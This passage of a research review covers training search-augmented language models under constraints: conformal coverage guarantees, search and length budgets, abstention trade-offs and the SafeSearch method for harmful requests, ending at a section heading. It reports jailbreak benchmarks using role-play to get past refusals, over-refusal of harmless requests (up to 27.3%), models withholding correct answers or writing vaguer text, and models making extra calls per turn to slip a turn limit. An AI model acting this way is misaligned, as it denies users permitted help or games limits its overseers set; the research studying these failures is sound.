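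Like the constraints used in training, the guarantee applies to an average. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that a system could meet a 90% guarantee by always covering 90% of people and never covering the other 10%. A developer can calibrate separately for groups known in advance if each has enough calibration data. But no method can guarantee exactly 90% for every individual question without strong assumptions, as *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes.

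The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a developer has only one. With 200 calibration questions, the finished system's true conformal coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so there is roughly a one-in-six chance that it is below 88%. Testing on 200 questions adds a similar amount of noise, so the small differences in conformal coverage between methods in the table mean little. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration questions, but some work on retrieval uses far fewer. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which removes doubtful claims from a written answer instead of returning several answers, calibrates on 30 questions in some experiments, which gives a standard deviation of about 5 points.

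A change in the questions can break the guarantee. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested filters that remove doubtful claims. When Llama-3.2-3B scored the claims and the calibration data came from a different source, the guarantee often failed on all three datasets. Recalibrating on examples from actual use can restore the guarantee, as it did for a rule that flags unsupported citations in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), although people then had more citations to review. In a search system, a new search index or an updated version of GPT-4o would also make the old calibration data unrepresentative.

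*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) raises another difficulty. Each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones, so its steps are not independent samples. CCPO largely avoids this by calibrating on whole questions. Its guarantee holds however the steps within an attempt depend on each other, as long as new questions resemble the calibration questions. But the guarantee covers only the final set of answers, not any single search or round.

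### Conformal thresholds in the training of the search model

*CAS* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction in the GRPO training of the search model itself. One threshold determines how many documents each search returns, with the aim of including the needed document 80% of the time. Another identifies rollouts whose final answer had a low probability under the model, and training gives these half the usual weight. This reduces the reinforcement of lucky guesses but keeps the full penalty for confident errors.

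The second threshold adjusts so that about a quarter of rollouts count as low-confidence, whether or not their answers are right, so it doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. The guarantee about documents may also not hold in practice, because Zhu and colleagues calibrated it on 239 prepared queries, while the trained model writes its own queries.

With a 3-billion-parameter model, CAS averaged 0.401 accuracy over seven question sets, compared with 0.336 for Search-R1. Zhu and colleagues report accuracy and the number of searches, but not how often the model was confidently wrong. A stronger guarantee that the needed document is included can also make the model's answers worse. Under a stricter target of 95%, the average number of documents rose from 3.4 to 4.8, and accuracy on questions that combine several facts fell from 0.328 to 0.234, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the extra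 irrelevant text.

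## How can a search model be trained to keep to a budget of searches?

The software around a search model can enforce a budget by refusing further queries, but the model has to learn how to use the searches it is allowed. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) taught this with a shaped reward in *One Policy, Any Budget*. Their system, AnySearch, answered more questions correctly than earlier search models while searching less. Other researchers have used Lagrange multipliers to limit text length or other resources, but they tested this method on mathematics, simulated apps and a gridworld, not on search. None of these experiments measured how often the models were confidently wrong.

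### The cost of another search

Google charges half a cent per query, which is the price of 20,000 to 100,000 output tokens from the small open models that Sun and colleagues trained. The model also has to read the retrieved text, which made up 51% to 69% of all tokens in their measurements. Each search makes the user wait longer, too.

Extra searches can also make answers worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, OverSearchQA, to measure this. About half of its nearly 1,200 questions have no proper answer, because they ask about the future, rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out essential information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The rest are answerable and similar in length and subject. A model gets credit on an unanswerable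 question if it declines to answer, expresses uncertainty or asks for clarification.

Their cost measure, tokens per correctness, divides the total cost of all responses by the number of correct ones, counting a proper abstention as correct. The cost of one response is:

cost = tokens written + 0.25 · tokens read + 500 · searches

A response that writes 300 tokens, reads 2,000 and uses two searches costs 1,800. If every response costs that much and half are correct, the score is 3,600. The weight of 500 tokens per search is far below Sun and colleagues' figure because it reflects the prices of commercial models, whose tokens cost much more. If a search costs half a cent, this weight implies a price of $10 per million output tokens. A developer with a cheap model and a paid search engine would need a much larger weight.

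Xie and colleagues tested nine models with and without search, allowing up to ten searches per question.

| | Answerable, correct | Unanswerable, abstained | Tokens per correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no search | 55.5% | 54.7% | 382 |
| Average, search | 68.8% | 47.7% | 765 |
| o4-mini, no search | 62.5% | 52.3% | 722 |
| o4-mini, search | 73.2% | 49.2% | 1,020 |
| Hermes3-3B, no search | 35.0% | 60.8% | 133 |
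| Hermes3-3B, search | 54.2% | 27.5% | 462 |

The paper reports that abstention fell by an average of 12.8% in relative terms, or 7 percentage points. Most of this fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B. In the other eight models, abstention fell by only 2.5 points on average, from 52.7% to 50.2%. Search therefore harmed abstention in most models, but usually not by much.

As o4-mini's limit rose from 0 to 19 search turns, accuracy on answerable questions improved greatly with the first search, peaked at around seven searches, and then levelled off. Meanwhile, abstention on unanswerable questions declined and the cost per correct response kept increasing.

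The reason may lie in the retrieved documents. Models abstained on fewer than 20% of unanswerable questions when the documents contained only material that seemed to support an answer, but on about 90% or more when they contained only signs that the question had no answer, such as a statement of uncertainty. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for these questions contained such signs, since people mostly write about what they know. Another search is therefore more likely to return material that seems to support an answer than a sign that the question has none.

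An alternative to limiting searches is to prompt the model to consider abstaining. In six of the models, such a prompt raised abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9%, and cut the cost per correct response by about a quarter. Unlike a budget, which treats all questions alike, the prompt mainly affects questions on which searching is futile.

### A cap, an average and a rate

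A budget of three searches could mean a limit on the average, a hard cap on every attempt, or a limit on how many attempts may use more than three. Suppose a model uses two searches on 80 of every 100 questions and seven on the other 20. Its average is exactly three, so it meets the first limit. A hard cap would cut off the 20 long attempts, which probably include those on the hardest questions. The model would also fail a limit that allows at most 5% of attempts to use more than three searches, because 20% of its attempts do.

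A limit on the average number of searches per question suits a developer who pays a monthly bill, since the model can use more searches on hard questions if it uses fewer on easy ones. It doesn't help a user waiting for one answer, who needs a cap on the searches for that question. Lagrange multipliers suit limits on averages and rates, because these change gradually as the policy changes. A cap doesn't need a multiplier, since software can count the searches and block any over the limit.

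### Showing the remaining budget, then hiding it

AnySearch gives the model a hard budget of B searches, after which it can only reason and answer. Sun and colleagues trained the model with GRPO for 500 steps, using budgets of one to five searches.

For the first 100 training steps, the software shows the model a line before each turn with the number of searches used, remaining and allowed in total. The prompt also includes an instruction to consider whether the model has enough information and whether another search is worthwhile. The budget starts at five searches and falls by one every 20 steps, so the model first learns to search when it has plenty of searches, then learns to use them selectively.

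For the other 400 steps, the software removes the running count and the extra instructions. The prompt still states the total budget, and the model can work out how many searches remain by counting its earlier queries in the text. The training procedure also selects the budget for each question, favouring budgets at which the model has recently been least accurate. A budget of one soon accounted for nearly 30% of the questions and a budget of five for about 12%.

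Hiding the running count of searches makes training match later use, when the model sees only the total budget. In tests on HotpotQA, models that trained with the count throughout and then lost it did noticeably worse, especially with small budgets. Models that never saw the count did worst. Restoring the count didn't improve the finished AnySearch model, which suggests that it had learned to keep track of its searches without it.

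### What a saved search earns

The reward adds 0.5 for a correct answer and 0.15 for the right format, subtracts up to 0.05 for excessive length, and includes a bonus for economy. For a correct answer, the bonus is:

0.3 · (share of the group that is correct) · (share of the budget unused) · (economy relative to the group)

The last factor is 1 for the correct attempt with the fewest searches, 0 for the one with the most, and in between for the others. Wrong answers get no bonus. Here is an invented group of five attempts with a budget of five searches, in which 60% are correct:

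| Attempt | Searches | Economy bonus | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 0.108 | 0.758 |
| Correct | 3 | 0.036 | 0.686 |
| Correct | 4 | 0 | 0.650 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 | 0.150 |

This method uses a shaped reward with no multiplier. The λ in the paper is the share of training budgets chosen evenly. The weight on using fewer searches rises with the group's accuracy, not with exceeding the search budget. The software enforces the cap regardless of the reward.

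The bonus can never make a wrong answer score above a correct one, but it can make a riskier answer worthwhile. Suppose 80% of the attempts in a group are correct, and the correct ones used either one search or two. Leaving aside the format reward, a correct answer earns 0.692 after one search, including a bonus of 0.192, and 0.5 after two searches, with no bonus. If the model has a 70% chance of being right after one search, stopping there earns 0.7 × 0.692, or 0.484, on average. Searching again to reach a 95% chance earns 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475. Stopping earns slightly more, even though the second search would prevent 25 errors per hundred questions.

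Reducing the bonus when a group of attempts has low accuracy protects hard questions from the pressure to search less. This weighting has no effect when every attempt is correct and the attempts differ only in how many searches they use. Sun and colleagues add the rewards before GRPO normalises them, so the normalisation cancels the weight.

### Seven question sets and unseen budgets

Sun and colleagues tested three models on seven question sets with a budget of five searches. StepSearch, the strongest baseline for two of the three models, rewards individual searches that find new information and penalises redundant ones. ZeroSearch trains with a language model in place of the search engine.

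| Average exact match | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.397 | 0.403 | 0.373 |
| ZeroSearch | 0.387 | 0.424 | 0.362 |
| StepSearch | 0.403 | 0.410 | 0.383 |
| AnySearch | 0.431 | 0.448 | 0.407 |

AnySearch beat the best baseline by 2.4 to 2.8 points. The baselines were given the budget only in the prompt, so part of the gain may reflect AnySearch's prior exposure to the task. The gain also depends on the choice of baseline, since Jin and colleagues had reported the same average of 0.431 for Search-R1 trained from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B instead of the instruction-tuned version.

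The paper measures efficiency as correct answers per search. Dividing accuracy by that figure gives the average number of searches per question, shown here for HotpotQA:

| Accuracy / searches per question | Budget | Search-R1 | StepSearch | AnySearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 37.5% / 1.8 | 38.8% / 1.4 | 39.8% / 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 36.4% / 1.5 | 35.0% / 1.2 | 40.2% / 1.1 |
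| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 35.1% / 1.5 | 33.9% / 1.7 | 37.8% / 1.2 |

None of these models came close to using its whole budget on average, so the economy bonus probably did more than the cap to reduce searching. An experiment with Qwen3-4B supports this. Removing the bonus raised its searches per question on 2WikiMultiHopQA from about 1.1 to 1.5 and lowered its accuracy from 37.5% to 34.8%.

The paper plots AnySearch's results for budgets of six to eight searches, which were not used in training, on one question set per model. Accuracy kept rising with the budget in all three plots. On Bamboogle, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 0.40 with five searches to 0.42 with eight, while Search-R1 levelled off at around 0.37. Bamboogle is so small that this gain amounts to two or three questions. The larger budgets did not reduce accuracy, but the results are weak evidence that the model used the extra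 searches well.

One of the paper's examples illustrates good use of a search budget. The question is when the people who captured Malakoff, a fortress in the Crimean War, came to the region around Philipsburg in the Caribbean. With a budget of six searches, Search-R1 stopped after two and answered 1631, the year the Dutch founded the town. AnySearch identified the captors as French, searched twice more and found the correct year, 1625.

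### Learned multipliers against fixed penalties

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) compared eleven training objectives, two of which use true multipliers. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mainly on AppWorld, where a model completes everyday tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. The budgets limited turns, calls to the apps or generated tokens. Unlike AnySearch, these models were shown their remaining budget at every turn, in testing as well as in training.

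The two constrained objectives, Rate and Dual, limit the share of attempts that go over budget. Both use the usual multiplier update but keep a separate multiplier for each budget. This prevents the model from breaking tight budgets and making up for it on generous ones. The penalty is capped so that a successful attempt over budget never scores below a failed attempt within budget. The Deliberative Searcher has no comparable protection against rewarding failure.

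The table shows six of the objectives. The last column gives the average gap, in percentage points, between each method's share of tasks solved within budget and the best method's share at the same budget.

| Objective | Treatment of an attempt that exceeds the budget | Gap to best |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | Multiplier, plus a penalty for the size of the excess | 2.9 |
| Gate | Earns nothing | 3.3 |
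| Sigmoid-Gate | Loses more as the excess grows | 3.8 |
| Gate-Neg | Earns −1 | 6.0 |
| Rate | Multiplier alone | 7.5 |
| Trunc | Software ends the attempt at the limit | 7.6 |

The multiplier alone did much worse than giving no reward to attempts over budget. Its penalty cancels out when every attempt in a group exceeds the budget, whereas Dual's second penalty still distinguishes a small excess from a large one. Dual leads Gate by 0.4 points, but most of the comparisons rest on a single training run, so the two are effectively tied. Multipliers have no clear advantage here over a well-chosen fixed rule.

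Gate also did better than Trunc, which suggests that models learn from attempts that exceed the budget. Unlike Trunc's cap, AnySearch's still allows an answer after it stops the searching, so the result may not apply to AnySearch.

Telling a model its budget had little effect unless training attached consequences to exceeding it. A model that saw the same budget information but was rewarded only for success often went over budget. Lamb and colleagues also found that models given a limit on turns learned to make more app calls per turn, up to about 1.9, compared with one for the model rewarded only for success. A search model with a limit on turns could likewise send several queries at once, so a developer who pays per query should set the limit in queries.

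No objective kept the models within budget every time. Gate-Neg generally came closest, but models trained with it solved fewer tasks within budget than those trained with Gate. Even with the capped multipliers, models may exceed the budget more often than permitted, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that enforcing a strict budget still requires a cutoff.

### A limit on average length

LACONIC applies a true multiplier to a reasoning model that doesn't search. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, maximise correct answers subject to a limit B on the average number of tokens per response. The policy's reward and the multiplier's update use slightly different costs:

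reward = correctness − λ · max((length − B)/B, 0)

λ ← λ + η · (average length/B − 1), kept between 0 and a ceiling

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a response of 3,000 tokens has a cost of 0.5, while responses of 500 and 1,900 tokens both have a cost of zero. The model therefore gains nothing by shortening a response that is already within budget. When Liu and colleagues rewarded every token saved, responses quickly shrank to almost nothing and accuracy dropped sharply. AnySearch also rewards savings within the budget, but only when the answer is correct.

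| 1.5-billion-parameter model, four mathematics tests | Correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO for correctness | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| LACONIC, budget 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| LACONIC, budget 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 |
| LACONIC, budget 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |

A budget of 2,000 tokens cut the length by more than half and lowered accuracy by less than a point. But the average length on the tests exceeded the budget in every row, by 23% at 2,000 tokens and 64% at 1,000. During training the average stayed near the budget, so this is another constraint that was met on the training questions but not on new ones. The tests also allowed responses of up to 32,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 in training. A search model that learned to keep to an average limit on easy questions could similarly exceed it on harder ones.

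Liu and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, using the clipped cost lowers the share of correct answers by at most the budget B divided by the maximum length. With a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000, the loss could be as large as 50 percentage points. They call this bound conservative, and the experiments are much better evidence that the loss is small.

### Did fewer searches make answers less reliable?

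Sun and colleagues compared AnySearch with an otherwise identical model trained without the economy bonus, using Qwen3-4B on about 12,600 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA. AnySearch got 417 questions right that the other model got wrong, and 77 wrong that the other model got right. It had stopped with searches left on 41 of those 77, so stopping early rarely lost it a correct answer in this test.

However, the test counts only correct answers. AnySearch doesn't state its confidence, and its reward treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so the reward still favors guessing over abstaining. Lamb and colleagues measured success and compliance, and Liu and colleagues measured accuracy and length. Xie and colleagues come closest to measuring reliability because they count abstentions, but they didn't ask the models how confident they were. They found that lowering the search limit made o4-mini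 better at declining unanswerable questions but, below about seven searches, worse at answering the others.

A budget could make a search model less reliable without changing its accuracy. Suppose a model has an answer with a 60% chance of being right, and one more search would show whether it is right but never supply a better one. Accuracy is 60% with or without that search, so AnySearch's reward favours skipping it. But the search would let the model mark the 40% of answers that are wrong as uncertain, which would raise its reliability from 0.6 to 1. It would also raise the Deliberative Searcher's reward by 0.4λ on average. CCPO also accounts for reliability, by minimising cost under a coverage constraint, but its controller doesn't decide when to search. AnySearch averages little more than one search even on HotpotQA's multi-article questions, which leaves little room for searches that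 only check an answer.

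## How much help do users lose when a model is held to a constraint?

A model trained to avoid confident errors may become less helpful because it declines questions it would have answered correctly, marks correct answers as uncertain, or gives shorter and vaguer answers. In published tests, trained models mostly kept their ability to answer, but the number of correct answers they no longer gave with confidence ranged from one or two to thirty per hundred questions. Whether this loss is worthwhile depends on how many errors the training prevents and how much harm each would have done.

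### The risk–coverage curve

Raising the cut-off for a confident answer lowers coverage and usually lowers risk, the share of confident answers that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage for every cut-off gives the risk–coverage curve, which dates from a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener, according to *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024).

*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) reports three points on such a curve for a system that retrieves documents and scores how much it can rely on them. The counts of correct and wrong answers can be calculated from the published accuracy.

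| Coverage | Accuracy of the answers given | Correct, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52.6% | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| 80% | 62.0% | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| 50% | 78.0% | 39.0 | 11.0 |

Declining the 20 questions with the least confident answers removes 17 wrong answers and 3 correct ones. Declining another 30 removes 19 wrong answers but nearly 11 correct ones, so users lose more correct answers for each further error avoided.

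A developer can limit risk and maximise coverage, or fix coverage and minimise risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, took the first approach with image classifiers. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, they guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while still classifying almost 60% of the test images. (They counted an error only if the right label was missing from the classifier's top five.)

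A limit on the false-certain rate is looser than the same limit on risk, because the false-certain rate is risk multiplied by coverage. A model that answers 10 of 100 questions confidently and gets 5 of those answers wrong has a false-certain rate of 5% but a risk of 50%.

The curve captures declined questions and correct answers marked uncertain, since both reduce coverage. It misses answers that become shorter or vaguer.

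### How costly does a confident error have to be?

One way to weigh errors against lost answers is to assign a penalty to each. Chow did this in the first work on classifiers that can reject a case, but El-Yaniv and Wiener objected that the penalty for a rejection is often hard to quantify, as *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) recounts. An evaluator can instead calculate how large the penalty for an error must be, relative to that for a lost answer, for the more cautious model to have the lower total penalty.

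The figures Yin and colleagues published for the Deliberative Searcher allow this calculation, though they did not make it themselves. Suppose a confident correct answer scores 1, an uncertain answer 0 and a confident error −c. On HotpotQA, 32% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers are confident and correct and 5% are confident and wrong, so its average score is 0.32 − 0.05c. R1-Searcher-7B, which was not trained to state its confidence, averages 0.56 − 0.35c. The two scores are equal when c is 0.24/0.30, or 0.8, and the Deliberative Searcher scores higher when c is above that.

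| | Deliberative Searcher-7B | R1-Searcher-7B | Break-even c | Break-even c if a correct, uncertain answer is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.32 − 0.05c | 0.56 − 0.35c | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.17 − 0.03c | 0.47 − 0.40c | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| MuSiQue | 0.05 − 0.02c | 0.26 − 0.65c | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| GAIA | 0.05 − 0.01c | 0.20 − 0.65c | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| xbench-deepsearch | 0.02 − 0.01c | 0.16 − 0.63c | 0.23 | 0.13 |

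Anyone who thinks a confident error does at least as much harm as a confident correct answer does good should therefore prefer the Deliberative Searcher on all five sets. The case is stronger in the last column, which gives half credit for correct answers marked uncertain. Half credit may be too much, because the user has to check an uncertain answer to find out whether it is right, and about half of the uncertain answers on HotpotQA are wrong.

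R1-Searcher is sometimes a weak baseline, though, because it can score below 0, which is what a system that never answered would score. At c = 1, the Deliberative Searcher scores 0.27 on HotpotQA and R1-Searcher scores 0.21, so both are worth having. On xbench-deepsearch they score 0.01 and −0.47, and nearly all of the Deliberative Searcher's advantage comes from giving so few confident answers. At c = 9, the penalty that corresponds to a confidence target of 90%, the Deliberative Searcher scores −0.13 even on HotpotQA. Its confident answers on HotpotQA are worth having only if c is below about 6.4.

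Yin and colleagues made a closer comparison by testing trained and untrained models with identical documents. On questions like those in training, the break-even cost of an error is about 0.3 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for the 72-billion-parameter one. These figures are rough because of rounding, but they suggest that the loss of confident correct answers is acceptable unless errors are fairly harmless.

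### A reward for making no mistakes at all

Shorter and vaguer answers are a bigger concern in long responses, where a model can avoid errors by writing less. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues tested an all-or-nothing reward on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. A response earns 1 if it contradicts none of the documents retrieved to check it, and 0 otherwise. Only the grader receives these documents. The model answers from memory, so the results apply to search models only by analogy.

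The training requests came from real conversations with chatbots. Before training, the researchers used Google to collect up to ten web pages for each request. During training, a retriever picks the eight passages most relevant to a response, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole response with those passages.

This reward strongly favours leaving out doubtful claims. If each claim in a biography has an independent 95% chance of being right, a biography with 30 claims has a 21% chance of containing no errors, and one with 13 claims has a 51% chance. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a correct answer, and a model trained only on this reward could learn to decline every question.

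Two other parts of the training keep the model answering. One is GRPO's penalty for departing from the starting model. When Chen and colleagues made it too weak in one experiment, the model wrote brief, uninformative responses. The other is a rule that stopped training if the model's score on any of ten tests of general usefulness fell by more than 10%. This was in effect a threshold on usefulness, enforced by stopping the run instead of adjusting a multiplier.

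For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of false claims in long responses fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, a relative reduction of 39.3%. It fell to 40.6% with training on VeriScore, which rewards the share of claims that the documents support. The average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but almost all the claims lost were false, since the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

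Counting correct claims doesn't measure whether they stayed equally specific, because "born in the 1960s" counts as much as an exact date. AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares the quality of whole responses, is a better test of vagueness. The 8-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate fell from 54.7% to 53.9% with the all-or-nothing reward and to 42.2% with VeriScore. Chen and colleagues found that VeriScore training led to more superficial text, which is safe to write because general statements are rarely false.

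The model lost more on short factual questions. The table covers PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The shares of correct answers and the abstention rates before training are calculated from the published error rates and the accuracy of attempted answers.

| % of questions, Qwen3-8B | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
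|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| PopQA, after | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 |
| GPQA, before | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| GPQA, after | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 |

The paper's summary reports 44.4% fewer incorrect answers on PopQA and 21.7% fewer on GPQA, but these are percentage points, and the relative reductions are 62% and 43%. On PopQA, the model gave 44 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and about 2 fewer correct ones. This trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 5% as much harm as a correct answer does good. On GPQA, where the starting model was right about half the time, the threshold is 21%. Abstaining loses more correct answers for each wrong answer avoided when the model knows more.

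When Chen and colleagues told the model to make its best guess, accuracy rose slightly, from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA. The training had therefore taught the model to withhold some correct answers that it could still produce. Average scores on the ten usefulness tests, which include mathematics, coding and following instructions, rose from 61.6 to 62.2 for the larger model and fell from 58.7 to 58.2 for the smaller one. These are good results, but the stopping rule used the same ten tests, so it ruled out large losses on them but not in other skills.

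### SafeSearch and the cost of avoiding harmful answers

Developers may want to limit harmful answers as well as wrong ones. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, found that harmful answers are often harder to limit when a model can search. A model without search will usually refuse to explain how to track someone's location without consent. With search, it may look up court cases about stalking and summarise them in a way that explains the methods.

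The researchers measured the share of harmful answers on three sets of requests written to provoke such answers. One set, WildTeaming, uses tricks such as role-play to get past a model's refusals.

| Harmful answers (%), Qwen2.5-7B | Redteaming Resistance Benchmark | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 16.2 | 14.3 | 81.7 |
| Search, no further training | 29.1 | 27.3 | 83.9 |
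| Search, trained for correct answers | 32.4 | 36.3 | 87.3 |
| SafeSearch | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

Search did not always make harmful answers more common. On StrongREJECT, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave slightly fewer harmful answers with search (7.9%) than without it (8.8%). On the two sets without such tricks, harmful answers were most common when the model had sent an unsafe query. But blocking unsafe queries in the finished model helped only a little, lowering the harmful share on StrongREJECT from 36.3% to 31.1%.

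SafeSearch instead trains the model on a mixture of factual questions and harmful requests. A correct answer to a factual question scores 1, with a small deduction for bad formatting. For a harmful request, a judge model decides whether the answer is safe. An unsafe answer scores −1.5. A safe answer scores from 1 for a flat refusal to 4 for a response that fully covers what the user can legitimately be told, so the model gets more reward for offering safe help than for refusing.

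The judge also scores each query, giving +1 if it is safe and −3.5 if it isn't, with less weight on later queries. These scores count for a hundredth as much as the answer's score, but training attaches each one to the end of its query, so the model can learn which query was unsafe. Without them, the harmful share on the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark was 8.9% instead of 2.2%. SafeSearch uses fixed weights, with no threshold or multiplier, so it doesn't impose a constraint in the strict sense.

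SafeSearch was as accurate as training for correct answers alone on TriviaQA (54.9%) and slightly more accurate on HotpotQA (39.8% compared with 38.3%). Safe answers to harmful requests also became more helpful on two of the three sets. On the third, WildTeaming, their average helpfulness fell from 2.88 to 2.16, but the two averages cover very different requests, because only about 13% of answers were safe before and 98% were safe afterwards.

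The same model supplied the reward and measured these gains, so SafeSearch may partly have learned to produce responses that this model scores highly. When Zhan and colleagues instead used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, which agreed with human annotators more often, SafeSearch's share of harmful responses rose to 7.2%, 5.9% and 15.7% on the three sets. These shares are still 79% to 85% lower than those from training on correct answers alone, but helpfulness no longer improved on any of the sets.

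The clearest loss appeared on 300 OR-Bench requests that look harmful but aren't. The model trained only for correct answers refused 1.0% of them, the untrained search model 5.4% and SafeSearch 12.1%. When trained without the reward for helpfulness, SafeSearch refused 27.3%. One user wanted harmless chemicals that would imitate a dangerous reaction in a video. SafeSearch declined and offered safe alternatives, which OR-Bench counts as a refusal although part of the response was useful. Tests of factual accuracy don't measure this loss because their questions don't look harmful.

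### Better answers or fewer answers?

The evidence that a constraint need not make a model less useful comes mainly from measures of ability. The Deliberative Searcher was at least as accurate as untrained models with the same documents, SafeSearch kept its factual accuracy, and Chen and colleagues' models did as well as before when they had to guess. But these measures don't show how many confident answers users receive, because a correct answer counts fully toward accuracy even if the model marks it uncertain, and a model that is forced to guess can't decline.

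Measures of what users receive suggest, by contrast, that models achieve low error partly by declining to answer. The evidence includes the Deliberative Searcher's 37% coverage on HotpotQA, the 55% abstention rate on PopQA and the refusals on OR-Bench. BAPO and AWA-RL, which reward abstention, made their gains with a smaller loss of help, giving one or two fewer correct answers per hundred questions in their main tests.

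A system can also answer fewer questions and still give more correct answers. *MuninAI* (2026) describes software that checks the work of existing models without retraining them. With the open model gpt-oss-20b, it reduced coverage from 84.4% to 62.8% and the error rate among attempted answers from 51.8% to 10.4%. Correct answers therefore rose from about 41 to 56 per hundred questions. Declining more questions could not have produced this increase by itself.

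To separate better answering from greater caution, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compare models at the same coverage. They give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first makes far fewer errors, but the second might do just as well if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers. At equal coverage, a trained model can have fewer errors for only two reasons:

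errors left = errors before − net errors corrected − errors withheld

If a model starts with 40 wrong answers out of 100 and corrects a net 5, it has 35 errors left. If it also declines 20 questions, 15 of which it would have got wrong, 20 errors remain among 80 answers, a risk of 25%.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, which gives abstention a fixed reward. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, the starting model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined. Filtering the starting model's own answers did equally well, at 84.6%, when the filter measured how much the meaning varied between repeated answers. A cruder filter based on word probabilities reached only 59.5%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with a net gain of about 5 correct per hundred attempted.

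This suggests that a developer can train for accuracy first and decide afterwards how often the model should decline to answer. Zhang and colleagues did this by filtering answers with a small classifier on the model's internal activations. At the same coverage, risk was on average 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage is modest, but the developer can also change the filter's cut-off at any time.

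Retraining TruthRL with a different reward for abstention barely changed its coverage. Terven and colleagues point out one possible reason in their own reward, where the penalty for answering cancels out in any group in which no attempt abstains. In the AWA-RL experiments, however, a higher fixed reward did increase abstention.

How often a model must decline to answer to stay within an error limit also depends on how well it ranks its answers. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) trains this ranking directly. Its method, CARE, pools answers to many questions, sorts them by confidence and finds the lowest cut-off that keeps risk within a limit. Correct answers are rewarded for being above the cut-off and wrong answers for being below it. With a cut-off of 0.5, for example, an answer with a confidence of 0.7 receives +0.04 if it is right and −0.04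 if it is wrong. Training repeats this for several limits, which encourages the model to distinguish between its good answers and its best ones.

One experiment compared CARE with a reward that pushes each confidence score towards 1 or 0 according to whether that answer is right. After training on HotpotQA, the share of questions that a model could answer at 5% risk rose from 12.3% to 23.6% on other tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Both figures use the confidence cut-off that works best on the test answers, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. Even with that advantage, a user who accepts 5% risk would get a confident answer to fewer than one question in four.

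## Do the gains hold when search results are missing, misleading or unused?

The gains hold only partly. When eight copies of a false claim enter the search index, search models no longer give most of the answers they previously got right. Training for correctness alone also makes models stop abstaining when the evidence is missing. Three methods published in 2026 reduce these failures, but all use fixed reward weights, so they don't show how a true constraint would perform under the same conditions.

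### How a constraint met in training can fail later

A multiplier responds to an average over the training questions, the search results for those questions and the grader's verdicts. It stops changing when training ends, so if the questions, results or verdicts are different when the model is in use, the model can exceed its limit and nothing will correct it.

Suppose a model gives a confident wrong answer 2% of the time when its searches find the necessary passage and 40% of the time when they don't. In training, the searches find the passage for 80% of questions, so the false-certain rate is 9.6%, within a 10% limit. With a search engine that finds the passage for only half the questions, the same model's rate is 21%. Questions whose passages are harder to find would also raise the rate.

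Constraints on correctness and length failed on new questions in the mathematics experiments by Girgis and colleagues and in LACONIC. The Deliberative Searcher kept its false-certain rate low on live web searches, but its smaller model did so by marking nearly every answer uncertain.

### Eight copies of a false claim

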